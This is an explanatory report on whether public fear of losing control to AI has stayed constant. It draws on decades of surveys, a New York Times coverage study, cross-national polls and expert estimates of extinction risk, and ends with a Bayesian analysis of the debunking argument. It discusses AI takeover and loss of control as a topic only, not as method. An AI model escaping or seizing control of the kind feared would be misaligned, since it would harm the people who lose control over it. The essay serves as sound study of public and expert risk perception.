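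The company warned against using its results to identify trends. It thought most people knew little about computers and were reacting to them as a symbol of rapid change, so their answers were "frozen in time".

### Did fear fall between 1971 and 1975?

Also in 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an alliance of computing associations, and *Time* magazine surveyed American adults. Of those surveyed, 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), an article in the magazine *Computer*, is probably based on this survey. Its title roughly matches both of Lee's attitudes.

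Four years later, only 37% of adults agreed with a similar statement and 50% disagreed, according to Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). David Ahl, who reported the results for the magazine, called this a "rather positive shift in attitude".

The 17-point drop is too large to be due to chance, which would explain only five or six points even if the 300 adults in the later survey had been a random sample. But the later survey reached a different kind of person. Ahl reported 843 responses from the United States and Germany between February and July 1975, and about a third of these people had training or experience in using computers. In Canada in 1971, only 13% of people reported any direct contact with one. People who know computers may well find them less dehumanising, so the figure could have dropped without anyone changing their mind.

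The published results also contradict each other. The article describes 36% of respondents as young people, but the table in Creative Computing lists 300 adults and 543 young people, which would make 64% young. Somebody probably swapped the two groups. If the mistake is in the table's headings, 40% of adults agreed, not 37%, and the apparent fall is a little smaller.

The Canadian survey gives a rough idea of how much survey results can differ when attitudes haven't had time to change. In 1971, 62% of Canadians agreed that computers make people feel like numbers, while 54% of Americans agreed with a similar statement. The differences in country and wording could account for the whole eight-point gap.

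Even if the fall is real, it is a fall in concern about dehumanisation, not about loss of control. None of the 17 statements in the 1975 survey was about machines escaping human control. The one that sounds closest was that a person today "cannot escape the influence of computers", and 92% of adults agreed. People who liked computers could also have agreed with it, and most of these adults did expect computers to improve education, law enforcement and health care, so the figure does not show almost universal dread.

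### Asking the same question twice

La Porte and Metlay (1974), in *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies*, asked 980 adults in 1972 and a fresh sample of 316 in 1974 whether certain technologies had made life better or worse. The share who thought automated factories had made life better hardly moved, from 64% to 67%, while the share who thought so of the atomic bomb fell from 49% to 26%. The two surveys can be compared fairly because they used the same wording and chose their samples in a similar way. They are good evidence that opinion changed about the bomb but not about automated factories.

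Unfortunately, La Porte and Metlay didn't ask about losing control. They asked about computers only in 1974, when 73% said computers had made life better and 14.5% said worse. They also found that 42% thought more technology would harm the privacy of personal records, far more than said the same of any other problem on their list.

Privacy was still a common worry at the end of the decade. At the start of 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a Harris survey in which 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life and slightly more than half thought they threatened privacy. Like Lee's result of 1963, this shows that many people can view computers favourably and still worry about them. But neither of the Harris questions was about losing control.

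In *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, Wagman (1983) gave 121 students at the University of Illinois a questionnaire with 100 statements about computers in ten areas of life. He concluded that two of the groups of answers reflected a concern that computers might eventually control society in an undesirable direction. As in the Canadian survey, the researcher's label is more alarming than the questions. The statements in those two groups were about such things as whether using computers devalues people and whether a computer could replace a counsellor, and none was about machines controlling anyone.

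The students weren't especially hostile either. Their average total was 404 on a scale from 100 to 700, where 400 is neutral. They were happiest about computers in criminal justice and least happy about computers in counselling. A student who dislikes the idea of confiding in a computer doesn't necessarily fear that it will take control.

An Australian survey published in 1983 found disquiet about the control that computers could exercise over people's lives, and much concern about jobs and dehumanisation. Its author suggested that attitudes might have changed since the North American research published in 1970. The American magazine survey of 1975 seemed to show people growing more comfortable with computers and the Australian one seemed to show the opposite, but both conclusions came from comparing different groups of people.

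The 1972 poll of computer scientists that Michie published asked the most direct question of the period, which was about a machine takeover. Half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk, whereas 28% of Canadians expected computers to take over their personal lives. This is weak evidence that experts were more frightened than the public, because a person can think a risk is substantial without expecting the event to happen. AI Impacts also notes that the published account gives little detail about how the poll was done.

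### Thirty years of the New York Times

Newspapers offer a way round the lack of repeated surveys, because old articles can be read again with the same questions in mind. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did this for the *New York Times*. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the articles that the paper published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". There were over 8,000.
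2. They paid three people online to rate each paragraph. The raters judged how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns it contained.
3. They counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one rater had marked that concern in at least one of its paragraphs.
4. For each year, they divided the number of these articles by the number of articles about AI.

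One of the concerns was loss of control, which the study defined as humans losing control of powerful AI systems. Its examples were Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. The share of AI articles expressing this concern was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s.

Coverage as a whole did not become more pessimistic in the same way. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But that ratio doesn't show how the particular worries changed. Concern about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988, when companies were failing to deliver machines that could recognise objects or reason like people. By the 2010s, worries about jobs, machines without ethics and losing control had all grown.

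The amount of coverage also changed, falling after 1987, reaching its lowest point in 1995 and rising steeply from late 2009, so the tripling probably understates how much more often readers came across the fear. If, for example, AI articles double as a share of the paper and the share of them that mention losing control triples, somebody who reads the whole paper meets the fear six times as often.

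### How reliable is the tripling?

The first weakness is that a paragraph counted as expressing a concern if even one rater marked it. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one rater had marked for it, and found that 81% expressed the concern. Requiring two votes removed all the false matches but also lost 41% of the genuine ones. They chose the looser rule because many concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, was mentioned only 231 times in the thirty years.

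If the raters were equally accurate about loss of control, around 44 of those 231 mentions were mistakes. The raters may have been less accurate, because killer drones are easier to recognise than a loss of control. A rater might reasonably have marked a paragraph that described a film about rebellious robots, or one that mentioned the fear in order to dismiss it. Nobody went back to look for paragraphs that all three raters had missed, so the test doesn't account for those either.

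Mistakes like these don't necessarily explain the rise, though. Suppose raters wrongly find the fear in 1% of AI articles in every period. If the true share rises from 2% to 8%, the study will report a rise from 3% to 9%, so a constant error rate makes a fourfold increase look threefold. To create a false rise, raters would have to wrongly find the fear more often in later articles than in earlier ones. That could happen if later articles referred to the *Terminator* films more often, but the study doesn't show how often this happened.

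The small numbers are a more serious problem. There were fewer than eight mentions a year on average, and probably fewer in the early years because AI was a smaller subject then. If two of a year's 50 articles about AI expressed the fear, the share would be 4%, and if a third did, it would be 6%. Comparing the 1980s with the 2010s is safer than comparing neighbouring years because it combines several years at each end, but "more than triple" is still only a rough figure for how much the fear grew.

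The choice of search words may also have affected the result. If a reporter in 1986 wrote that computers were taking over, the study would have missed it unless the same paragraph mentioned AI or robots. By 2015, a reporter with the same worry would have been much more likely to call the machines AI. Dividing by the number of AI articles doesn't solve this, because the missing articles were never counted. The study also treated fears of a "singularity" in which machines replace or kill humans as a separate concern, so the figures for loss of control may leave out some fears of a takeover in every period.

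To find out whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the raters' judgements and applied it to comments about AI on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015. In a check of 100 posts, about 80% of those it labelled as fear of losing control were labelled correctly. The trend on Reddit resembled the one in the newspaper, so the later part of the rise is less likely to have been just a habit of *Times* reporters. But the Reddit data cover only five years, and people who discuss AI there are not a random sample of the public.

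A newspaper can also print more about a fear because experts have started to discuss it, even if ordinary readers feel much as they did before. Horvitz co-chaired a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future of the field, and the *Times* ran a front-page story about its meeting in 2009, shortly before the coverage began to rise. The study quotes a *Times* article from that year about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. This report of expert concern is counted in the same way as a letter from a worried reader.

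The rise is probably real despite these problems, though its size is uncertain. If the true share had stayed level, only an unlucky combination of them would produce a threefold rise, and at least one, steady error by the raters, would make a rise look smaller.

### The missing decades

The *Times* figures start in 1986, about forty years after newspapers introduced their readers to electronic computers. Fast and Horvitz tried to go back to 1956, but they had only short summaries of the earlier articles. They found only 40 summaries that mentioned AI, the first from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. The robots were mostly guided missiles in the 1950s and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The first article they found that expressed worry about AI taking jobs dates from the early 1980s, as does the first report of a robot killing a factory worker.

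This evidence was too limited to measure how the fear changed. It also doesn't show that the fear was absent, because a summary may leave out an article's worried paragraph, and a worried journalist may have written "electronic brain" instead of the words searched for. Martin's study of headlines covers only 1946 and 1947, so it can't measure the change either.

The gap matters because the rise after 1986 could fit several histories. The fear may have been low from the start and then grown, or it may have been high in 1950, fallen as people got used to computers that did the payroll, and risen again. In the second case, a person who compared only 1950 with 2015 might find the same amount of fear in both years and wrongly call it constant.

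### Polls since 2015

In 2015 the British Science Association reported a poll in which one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. Fast and Horvitz cite this poll and a 2016 poll by the television programme *60 Minutes* as evidence of increasing existential fear. But they also say that such polls were recent and that nobody had repeated them. A poll taken only once can't show whether more people are afraid than before.

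One in three is close to the 28% of Canadians who in 1971 expected computers to take over their lives. But the two figures are not a fair test of whether the fear stayed level over those 44 years, because the polls come from different countries and asked different questions. The Canadians were judging whether computers would take over their personal lives, which might mean no more than a daily nuisance. The later question was about a threat to humanity, which could also include deliberate misuse.

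In the Future of Life Institute's more recent poll, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait. The closest match in the old surveys is from 1971, when 43% of Canadians thought people were going too far in using computers. The newer figure is again higher, but the difference is again weak evidence that fear has grown. The Canadians were judging machines that already sent them bills, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and it is easier to favour waiting for something when nobody has to give anything up. The institute was also campaigning for a ban, so it had an interest in the result, although that doesn't make the figure wrong.

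People may also prefer to wait without being afraid. Someone may think a catastrophe is very unlikely and still want scientists to check first, as most people would want engineers to inspect a new bridge. To compare levels of fear over time, pollsters need to ask how worried people are and about what, then ask again later in the same words.

### Presence and level

There is good evidence for presence, the claim that somebody has voiced the fear in every period. An American weekly reported the fear in 1950, and a newspaper was still trying to calm it in 1962. In 1971 more than a quarter of Canadians agreed that computers would take over their personal lives, and in the 1980s *Times* articles occasionally mentioned losing control of AI. The evidence comes almost entirely from a few rich countries, and one could argue that the Canadian statement was too vague to count. But the fear is very unlikely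 to have disappeared completely in any decade since the first computers.

The best long series, which is based on newspapers, shows a substantial rise in fear between the 1980s and 2016. Anyone who thinks the amount has stayed the same has to explain that rise away or argue that newspapers are a poor guide to the public. The second argument is reasonable, but it only removes the best evidence about public fear and doesn't show that the fear was constant. Surveys can't replace that evidence, because the fair comparisons among them are about factories and atomic bombs. The level of fear before 1986 is unknown, and the Future of Life Institute's single poll can't show a trend since 2016.

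## Does the fear follow what machines can do?

The public's fear only loosely follows what machines can do. Worry about AI jumped when ChatGPT appeared but has changed little since 2023, although the machines have improved enormously. It also differs greatly between countries where people can use the same machines. Experts respond more directly to new capabilities, but not always by becoming more afraid.

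### Four explanations

People have offered four main explanations for why the fear returns, and each predicts something different about when the fear will rise, where it will be strongest and who will feel it most.

Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, thought the fear was largely a cultural myth. He called this "unreasoning human fear of robots" the "Frankenstein complex" and blamed it on Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and the films that followed. From 1939 he wrote stories about helpful robots to combat it. But he also wrote that as human control over a machine decreases, the machine becomes frightening "in exact proportion", and a fear that grew in that way would be reasonable.

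The psychologist Amy Orben thinks worries about technology go round in a cycle. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people start to worry about what it does to the vulnerable, usually children.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look tough on a new industry, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology.
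4. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 a paediatrician, Mary Preston, concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Hardly any parents worry about radio drama now.

A third explanation is that people are really worried about jobs, war or politics, and express this as fear of machines. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives an early example of mixed motives. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe in Venice, wrote to the city's ruler attacking the printing press. He said cheap books were teaching young girls to sin, but he also complained that printers were getting rich while writers lived like beasts.

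The last explanation is that people fear losing control to machines because machines are becoming more capable.

| Explanation | When fear should rise | Where it should be strongest | Who should fear most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural myth | When frightening stories are popular | Where people grow up with such stories | People who know machines mainly from fiction |
| Panic cycle | When a new technology spreads, before people get used to it | Where the technology is newest | People who didn't grow up with it |
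| Displaced worry | When jobs are scarce or war seems near | Where people distrust employers or the government | People with the most to lose |
| Capability | When machines can do more | Much the same wherever people use the same machines | People who know the machines best |

The explanations can be true together. A new capability may frighten people more if they have already seen a film about it.

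### A fear with a starting date

If fear of technology came from human nature or from very old stories, people should have felt it throughout the Industrial Revolution. In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. In the late eighteenth century, only a few intellectuals realised how important technology would become, and they weren't necessarily anxious about it. When Benjamin Franklin saw the first hot-air balloons, he foresaw that air power would transform war and hoped this would persuade rulers that war was foolish. From about the 1860s, trains and electric light changed daily life in the cities, and ordinary people talked a lot about technological progress, but not about an apocalypse. Some Christian movements had looked forward to the world being transformed, but by Christ rather than by machines.

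Immediately after the First World War, nearly every commentator in the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. By then *Frankenstein* had been in print for a century and Butler's letter was 55 years old, so the stories were not enough to create a popular fear of this kind, even if they later influenced the form it took. Čapek's play about a robot revolt came out two years after the war ended, when audiences had just seen what factory-made weapons could do to people.

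What machines could do doesn't fully explain the shock of the war either. Landau-Taylor points out that it killed about the same share of people as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars. He thinks it was so shocking because many people had believed that humanity was leaving war behind. But he also thinks they were right to infer from the new weapons that later ones would be more destructive.

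Landau-Taylor gives examples instead of counting books or newspapers, so he may have missed earlier fears. He is also writing about the end of civilisation, which is different from losing control to machines. Butler's machines take over and then treat people kindly, and a Victorian reader could have dreaded that without expecting anyone to die. So Landau-Taylor's dates are strong evidence against a timeless fear of technological apocalypse, but weaker evidence against an older unease about being ruled by machines.

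### Booms and winters

AI research has gone through several "winters", in which funding and confidence collapsed after researchers had promised too much. If fear follows what machines can do, it should grow when AI makes progress and at least stop growing when AI disappoints.

Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, studied how magazines wrote about AI before and during the first of these winters, which came in the early 1970s. They collected 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, and closely read about 100 from each. They wanted to know how the idea of a computer that thinks like a person became a powerful myth, and they found that three habits had helped:

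- **Borrowed words.** Writers described machines in terms that people use for minds. In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above an article about a robot's sense of touch.
- **Appeals to the future.** Writers presented what AI couldn't yet do as something it soon would. One article in 1960 suggested that AI might help to cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer was an error in a control system.
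- **Constant argument.** Sceptics and believers disputed whether a thinking machine was possible, and the dispute kept people interested. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it.

The argument continued through the hopeful 1960s and the AI winter that followed, which suggests that interest in thinking machines didn't depend on how well research was going. Natale and Ballatore also found that AI researchers spread the myth themselves, whereas Martin had mostly blamed journalists.

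But the myth they describe is mainly a hope. They didn't measure fear, and the two magazines were written for scientists and engineers. They borrow from the media scholar Vincent Mosco the view that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead", and they argue that scholars should look for the same kinds of causes behind true beliefs and false ones. Calling the idea a myth therefore doesn't mean that it is false, or that fear of AI is baseless.

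The *New York Times* figures provide a rough check on the later dates. AI coverage shrank as the boom of the 1980s ended and was at its lowest in 1995. The next year, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game under tournament conditions. People had long treated chess as a test of high intelligence, but the steep rise in coverage didn't begin until late 2009. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, may have kept the rise going but can't have started it, because most AI researchers embraced it only after 2012.

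ChatGPT had a much clearer effect. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in an annual survey series that now covers 32 countries, found that attitudes changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and haven't changed much since. Landau-Taylor notes that the Doomsday Clock, which a group of atomic scientists has used since 1947 to publicise the danger of nuclear war, first cited AI in 2024.

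In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026) and its earlier surveys. That rise counts against the claim that the fear never responds to what machines can do, since ChatGPT had shown people something they had not seen a machine do before, and they could test it themselves for free. But a fear that followed capability closely would have kept rising after 2023, and the share rose by only two points in the year to June 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) records that by about May 2026 the best AI model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person roughly three hours. Most people probably don't follow such measurements, and some may have become used to AI as it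 improved.

### Japan and the West

Many people believe that the Japanese love robots and Westerners fear them. In 2004, the researcher Frédéric Kaplan argued that this is because making something partly human and partly machine breaks a taboo in the West, as it does in *Frankenstein*, but not in Japan. If he is right, the Japanese should be noticeably less afraid.

In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people in Britain and Japan to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. About 71% of the Japanese participants said something negative, compared with 48% of the British. The Japanese were also more likely to worry about effects on people's minds and on society, such as laziness, unemployment or a loss of what it means to be human (38% against 13%).

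The samples weren't very good. Most participants were students, and the researchers found the British ones through people who had already taken part in robot experiments and whose friends may also have liked robots. But the difference is the reverse of the stereotype, and a modest bias is unlikely to have hidden a strong Western taboo.

Earlier, Christoph Bartneck, with Suzuki, Kanda and Nomura, had given 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Syrdal and colleagues, summarizing Bartneck's surveys with this questionnaire, report that the Japanese were not significantly more positive than the Dutch or the Americans, and were more negative in some respects. They add that the questionnaire was developed from Japanese answers and may not measure quite the same thing elsewhere. In a later comparison, Japanese people expressed more positive attitudes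 to robots than Dutch people, but the two groups showed no such difference on a test of automatic associations. So Japan and the West may differ, but not by enough, or consistently enough, to support the stereotype.

Stories seem to shape how people imagine robots in both Britain and Japan. When Syrdal and colleagues asked where people's impressions of humanoid robots came from, 87% of the British and 80% of the Japanese whose answers they tabulated named fiction, either alone or with factual sources. But people in the two countries drew different worries from the stories, so the stories don't determine what people feel.

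National samples give a better picture of attitudes to AI, though not to robots. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report surveys in 25 countries. These are some of the shares of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
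| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Japan and Germany are almost identical in this comparison. Germany differs more from the United States than from Japan, and Japan differs more from South Korea than from Germany, so a division between East and West explains very little.

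Even Japan's fairly low figure needs careful interpretation. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes an annual report on AI, finds that Japanese people are among the least likely to agree with statements about AI, whether the statements express excitement or nervousness. Someone who rarely agrees with survey statements will seem calm when asked about nervousness and gloomy when asked about excitement. Poushter and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to choose between concern and excitement, but more than half of the Japanese respondents chose the middle answer.

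Differences between countries are strong evidence that capability alone doesn't explain public fear. South Koreans and Italians could use much the same chatbots in 2025, but Italians were three times as likely to be mainly concerned about AI. AI improved equally for everyone between 2024 and 2025, but Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about it rose by 14 percentage points in India, more than in any other country surveyed.

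Trust in government may explain part of this. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22% of Greeks did, and Greeks were more than twice as likely as Indians to be mainly concerned about AI. People who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. These results fit the idea that worry about politics turns into worry about machines. But the worry about machines may also be sensible, since a powerful technology is more dangerous under a government that can't regulate it.

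### Who is afraid?

If the panic cycle explains the fear, older people should be the most worried. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, a study of why people think new things corrupt the young, notes that complaints about the printing press mostly date from when it was new. Poushter and colleagues did find older adults more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. People who are online almost constantly were also more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI.

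But young people in the United States are becoming more worried about AI, even though the young are supposed to be the first to get used to a new technology. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) shows their concern still growing in June 2026 and their excitement falling. They may calm down later. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes how privacy panics over inventions from portable cameras to drones faded as people adapted, and suggests that some of the present concern about AI could fade too.

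The fear of losing control differs from Orben's panics in other ways. Parents stopped worrying about radio when television came, but writers have worried about computers taking over since about 1950. Orben's theory would fit almost any history if each new kind of computer counted as the start of a new cycle. She also notes that people who spread a panic usually fear for others, such as children, and rarely for themselves. People who warn about losing control to machines expect to lose it along with everyone else. Her account comes closest to this fear when she cites a 1998 finding that 53% of policymakers thought technology was an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

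Worry about jobs accounts for some of the general concern about AI. TechSpot (2026), reporting on the Pew survey, calls job loss a leading worry. The loudest complaints tend to come from people whose skills are threatened. Transformer notes that many graduates now alarmed about AI hardly cared about self-checkout machines, and that the Luddites were relatively skilled workers too.

But this doesn't explain the fear of machines taking over nearly as well. The most fearful Canadians in the 1971 survey were outside paid work, so most had no job to lose to a computer. Fear of war doesn't explain it well either. People afraid of nuclear weapons could worry about them directly, and the dates fit poorly. Fear of a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block out the sun, spread in the 1980s, but *New York Times* articles about AI were less likely to mention losing control then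 than in the 2010s.

### The people who build the machines

People who build AI see what it can do before the public does, and they depend less on films and newspapers. If the danger grows with capability and they judge it well, they should have become more worried over time.

Some people's fear did grow as machines improved. Wiener became much more worried once Samuel's program had learned to play draughts well. Samuel was also responding to what machines could do, but he was still unworried after 20 more years of progress.

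Polls of experts began early but are hard to compare:

- The 1972 poll about a machine takeover, which AI Impacts summarises, recorded answers in words such as "negligible" and "substantial", not as probabilities.
- Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that machines as capable as people, and then superintelligence, would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.
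- In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These figures appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The last two do not show a drop from one in three to 5%, because many bad outcomes are far less severe than extinction. Researchers disagreed sharply in 2023. Half of them gave 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher figures, which pulled the mean above the median.

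The 2023 poll was one of a series that the same researcher led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than they had estimated in 2022. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) says that the release of ChatGPT had significantly affected how they saw progress. So experts do revise their views of capability quickly. Even with this earlier date, 68% of the researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

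Experts are also more hopeful than the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public predicted a positive effect. "Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were the most hopeful group, at 69.8%. This seems to count against the idea that people who know the machines best fear them most, though someone can expect AI to do good and still see a real chance of catastrophe. In 2023, nearly half of the researchers who were optimistic overall gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Many AI experts also had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree*, so they may know how to build a machine without having thought about how people could lose control of it.

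The most alarming estimates come from individuals at or near the leading companies. Klainerman (2026) cites two in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both are far above the researchers' median of 5%, but journalists have an incentive to quote the most frightening estimate they can find. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard also gave high estimates, with a median between 40% and 60% for extinction or severe loss of power before the event began. The organisers attributed much of the gap with AI researchers to who had chosen to attend, though the wording of the question and the date also differed.

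Company heads are an even worse guide to the trend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. It also gives Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong. Altman wrote this in 2015 and Musk said this in 2017, years before ChatGPT. They were afraid of machines that nobody had built yet, so they can't have been reacting to what their own companies' models could do.

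### Why the dates can't settle it

Capability, publicity and investment usually rise together. A company releases a better model, newspapers write about it, investors put in more money, and the company spends it on developing and promoting a still better one. If fear rises at the same time, any of the three could be the cause.

Suppose a country's best AI system passes 10% of a set of tests one year, 20% the next and 40% the year after. Over the same three years, the country's newspapers print 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 articles about AI, and the share of people afraid of losing control to machines is 15%, 20% and 30%. Fear rises by five points and then by ten, in exact proportion to the rises in both the test results and the number of articles. No calculation with these numbers can show whether people were responding to the machines or to the newspapers.

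We can tell the two apart by looking at the few periods when they changed separately. Around 1950, newspapers spread alarm about electronic brains, although the machines could only calculate. So publicity can cause fear without any present danger. From 1987 to 1995, computers kept getting faster while the *New York Times* wrote less and less about AI, so its readers had fewer chances to encounter the fear. Since 2023, AI has improved quickly, but attitudes have stayed much the same in most of the countries that Ipsos surveys.

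In all three periods, public fear followed what people heard and saw more closely than what machines could do. But most people can learn about a new capability only from publicity. Someone frightened by an accurate report that an AI system broke into a company's computers is responding, indirectly, to what the system can do. How closely public fear follows machines' capabilities therefore depends a good deal on how accurately reporters describe them.

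Fear can also come before the capability, and it may have helped produce today's AI. Landau-Taylor writes that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to create their AI companies by predicting imminent superintelligence, which he thinks would probably exterminate humanity.

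## Would a constant fear tell us anything about the danger?

A fear that stayed the same whatever machines could do would tell us almost nothing about how dangerous they are. Neither people who think the danger is real nor people who think it is imaginary could therefore use the fear's long history as proof.

### The debunking argument

The debunking argument goes from the history of the fear to a verdict on AI in four steps:

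1. The fear of losing control to machines appears whatever machines can do.
2. So its cause has nothing to do with how dangerous machines are.
3. So the fear is no evidence of danger.
4. So the current concern about AI is unfounded.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics. "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," he writes of people who think AI could end humanity, and he then asks why they say it. He suggests that nuclear weapons, which really could have destroyed whole societies, taught people to expect catastrophe from other technologies. He also thinks that Americans have lost faith in their country's ability to manage change, and that scary stories attract larger audiences than happy ones.

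All of these explanations could be correct without making AI any safer. They would explain why people believe something false, but Lewis first has to show that it is false. His main reason for thinking so is that earlier panics came to nothing, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on what caused the fear.

The investor Marc Andreessen is more careful in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He writes that the fear of our own technology destroying us is "deeply coded into our culture", from the Greek myth of Prometheus, who gave people fire, to the *Terminator* films. But he admits that a moral panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He relies more on the claim that AI isn't alive and so has no goals, which is close to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960. His case therefore depends on whether that claim is right and answers the warnings, and the history of the fear doesn't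 help settle that.

The last step of the debunking argument doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a man believes his house has a gas leak because a fortune-teller told him so, then learns that she says this to all her clients. He has lost his reason for believing in the leak, but he hasn't learned that his pipes are sound. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, makes the general point that a debunking argument can show that a belief is unjustified, but can't show on its own that it is false.

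The word "unfounded" can mean either that there is no danger or that worried people have no good reason to worry. If it means the first, the fourth step is a mistake. If it means the second, the step works only for people whose sole reason to worry is the fear itself or the fact that many others share it.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, makes it easier to see how much a constant fear could matter. In its odds form, the rule is:

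new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that people would lose control of advanced AI unless they took special care to prevent it. Suppose someone starts by giving this a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers in this example are invented.

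| Observation | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are afraid, and would be equally likely to be afraid either way | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 10% |
| People are afraid, and are slightly more likely to be if the danger is real | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Concern rises among people who understand the machines | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 18.2% |

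In the last row, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18.2%. The first row is the case where the first three steps of the debunking argument are right. The odds don't change there, so the estimate stays at 10% instead of dropping to zero.

The fear would count against the danger only if people were more likely to feel it when there was no danger than when there was. Swapping the probabilities in the second row would lower the estimate, but only to 9.5%. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls a way of forming beliefs "anti-reliable" if it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such cases are rare. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is unreliable but not anti-reliable, since it is right half the time.

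Fear of machines could be anti-reliable if people feared new machines while they were weak and relaxed as they became powerful. The alarm about the weak "electronic brains" of 1950 fits this pattern, but the jump in worry when ChatGPT appeared doesn't.

The second row also shows why people learn little from a fear they expected to find. If nobody had ever worried about machines, the likelihood ratio would be 0.05 divided by 0.10, and the estimate would fall to 5.3%. Universal calm would have been more informative than the fear is, because it would have been more surprising.

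The debunking argument can still lower someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a woman raised her estimate from 10% to 18.2% because she thought widespread fear was twice as likely if the danger was real. If she learns that people would have been just as afraid even if it wasn't, she should go back to 10%. She has no reason to go lower, and her original 10% had to come from something other than the fear, such as what she knew about the machines.

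### When a belief's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry reminded people of this when other countries considered bans. But the ban's origin doesn't matter, because overwhelming evidence from other sources shows that smoking is harmful.

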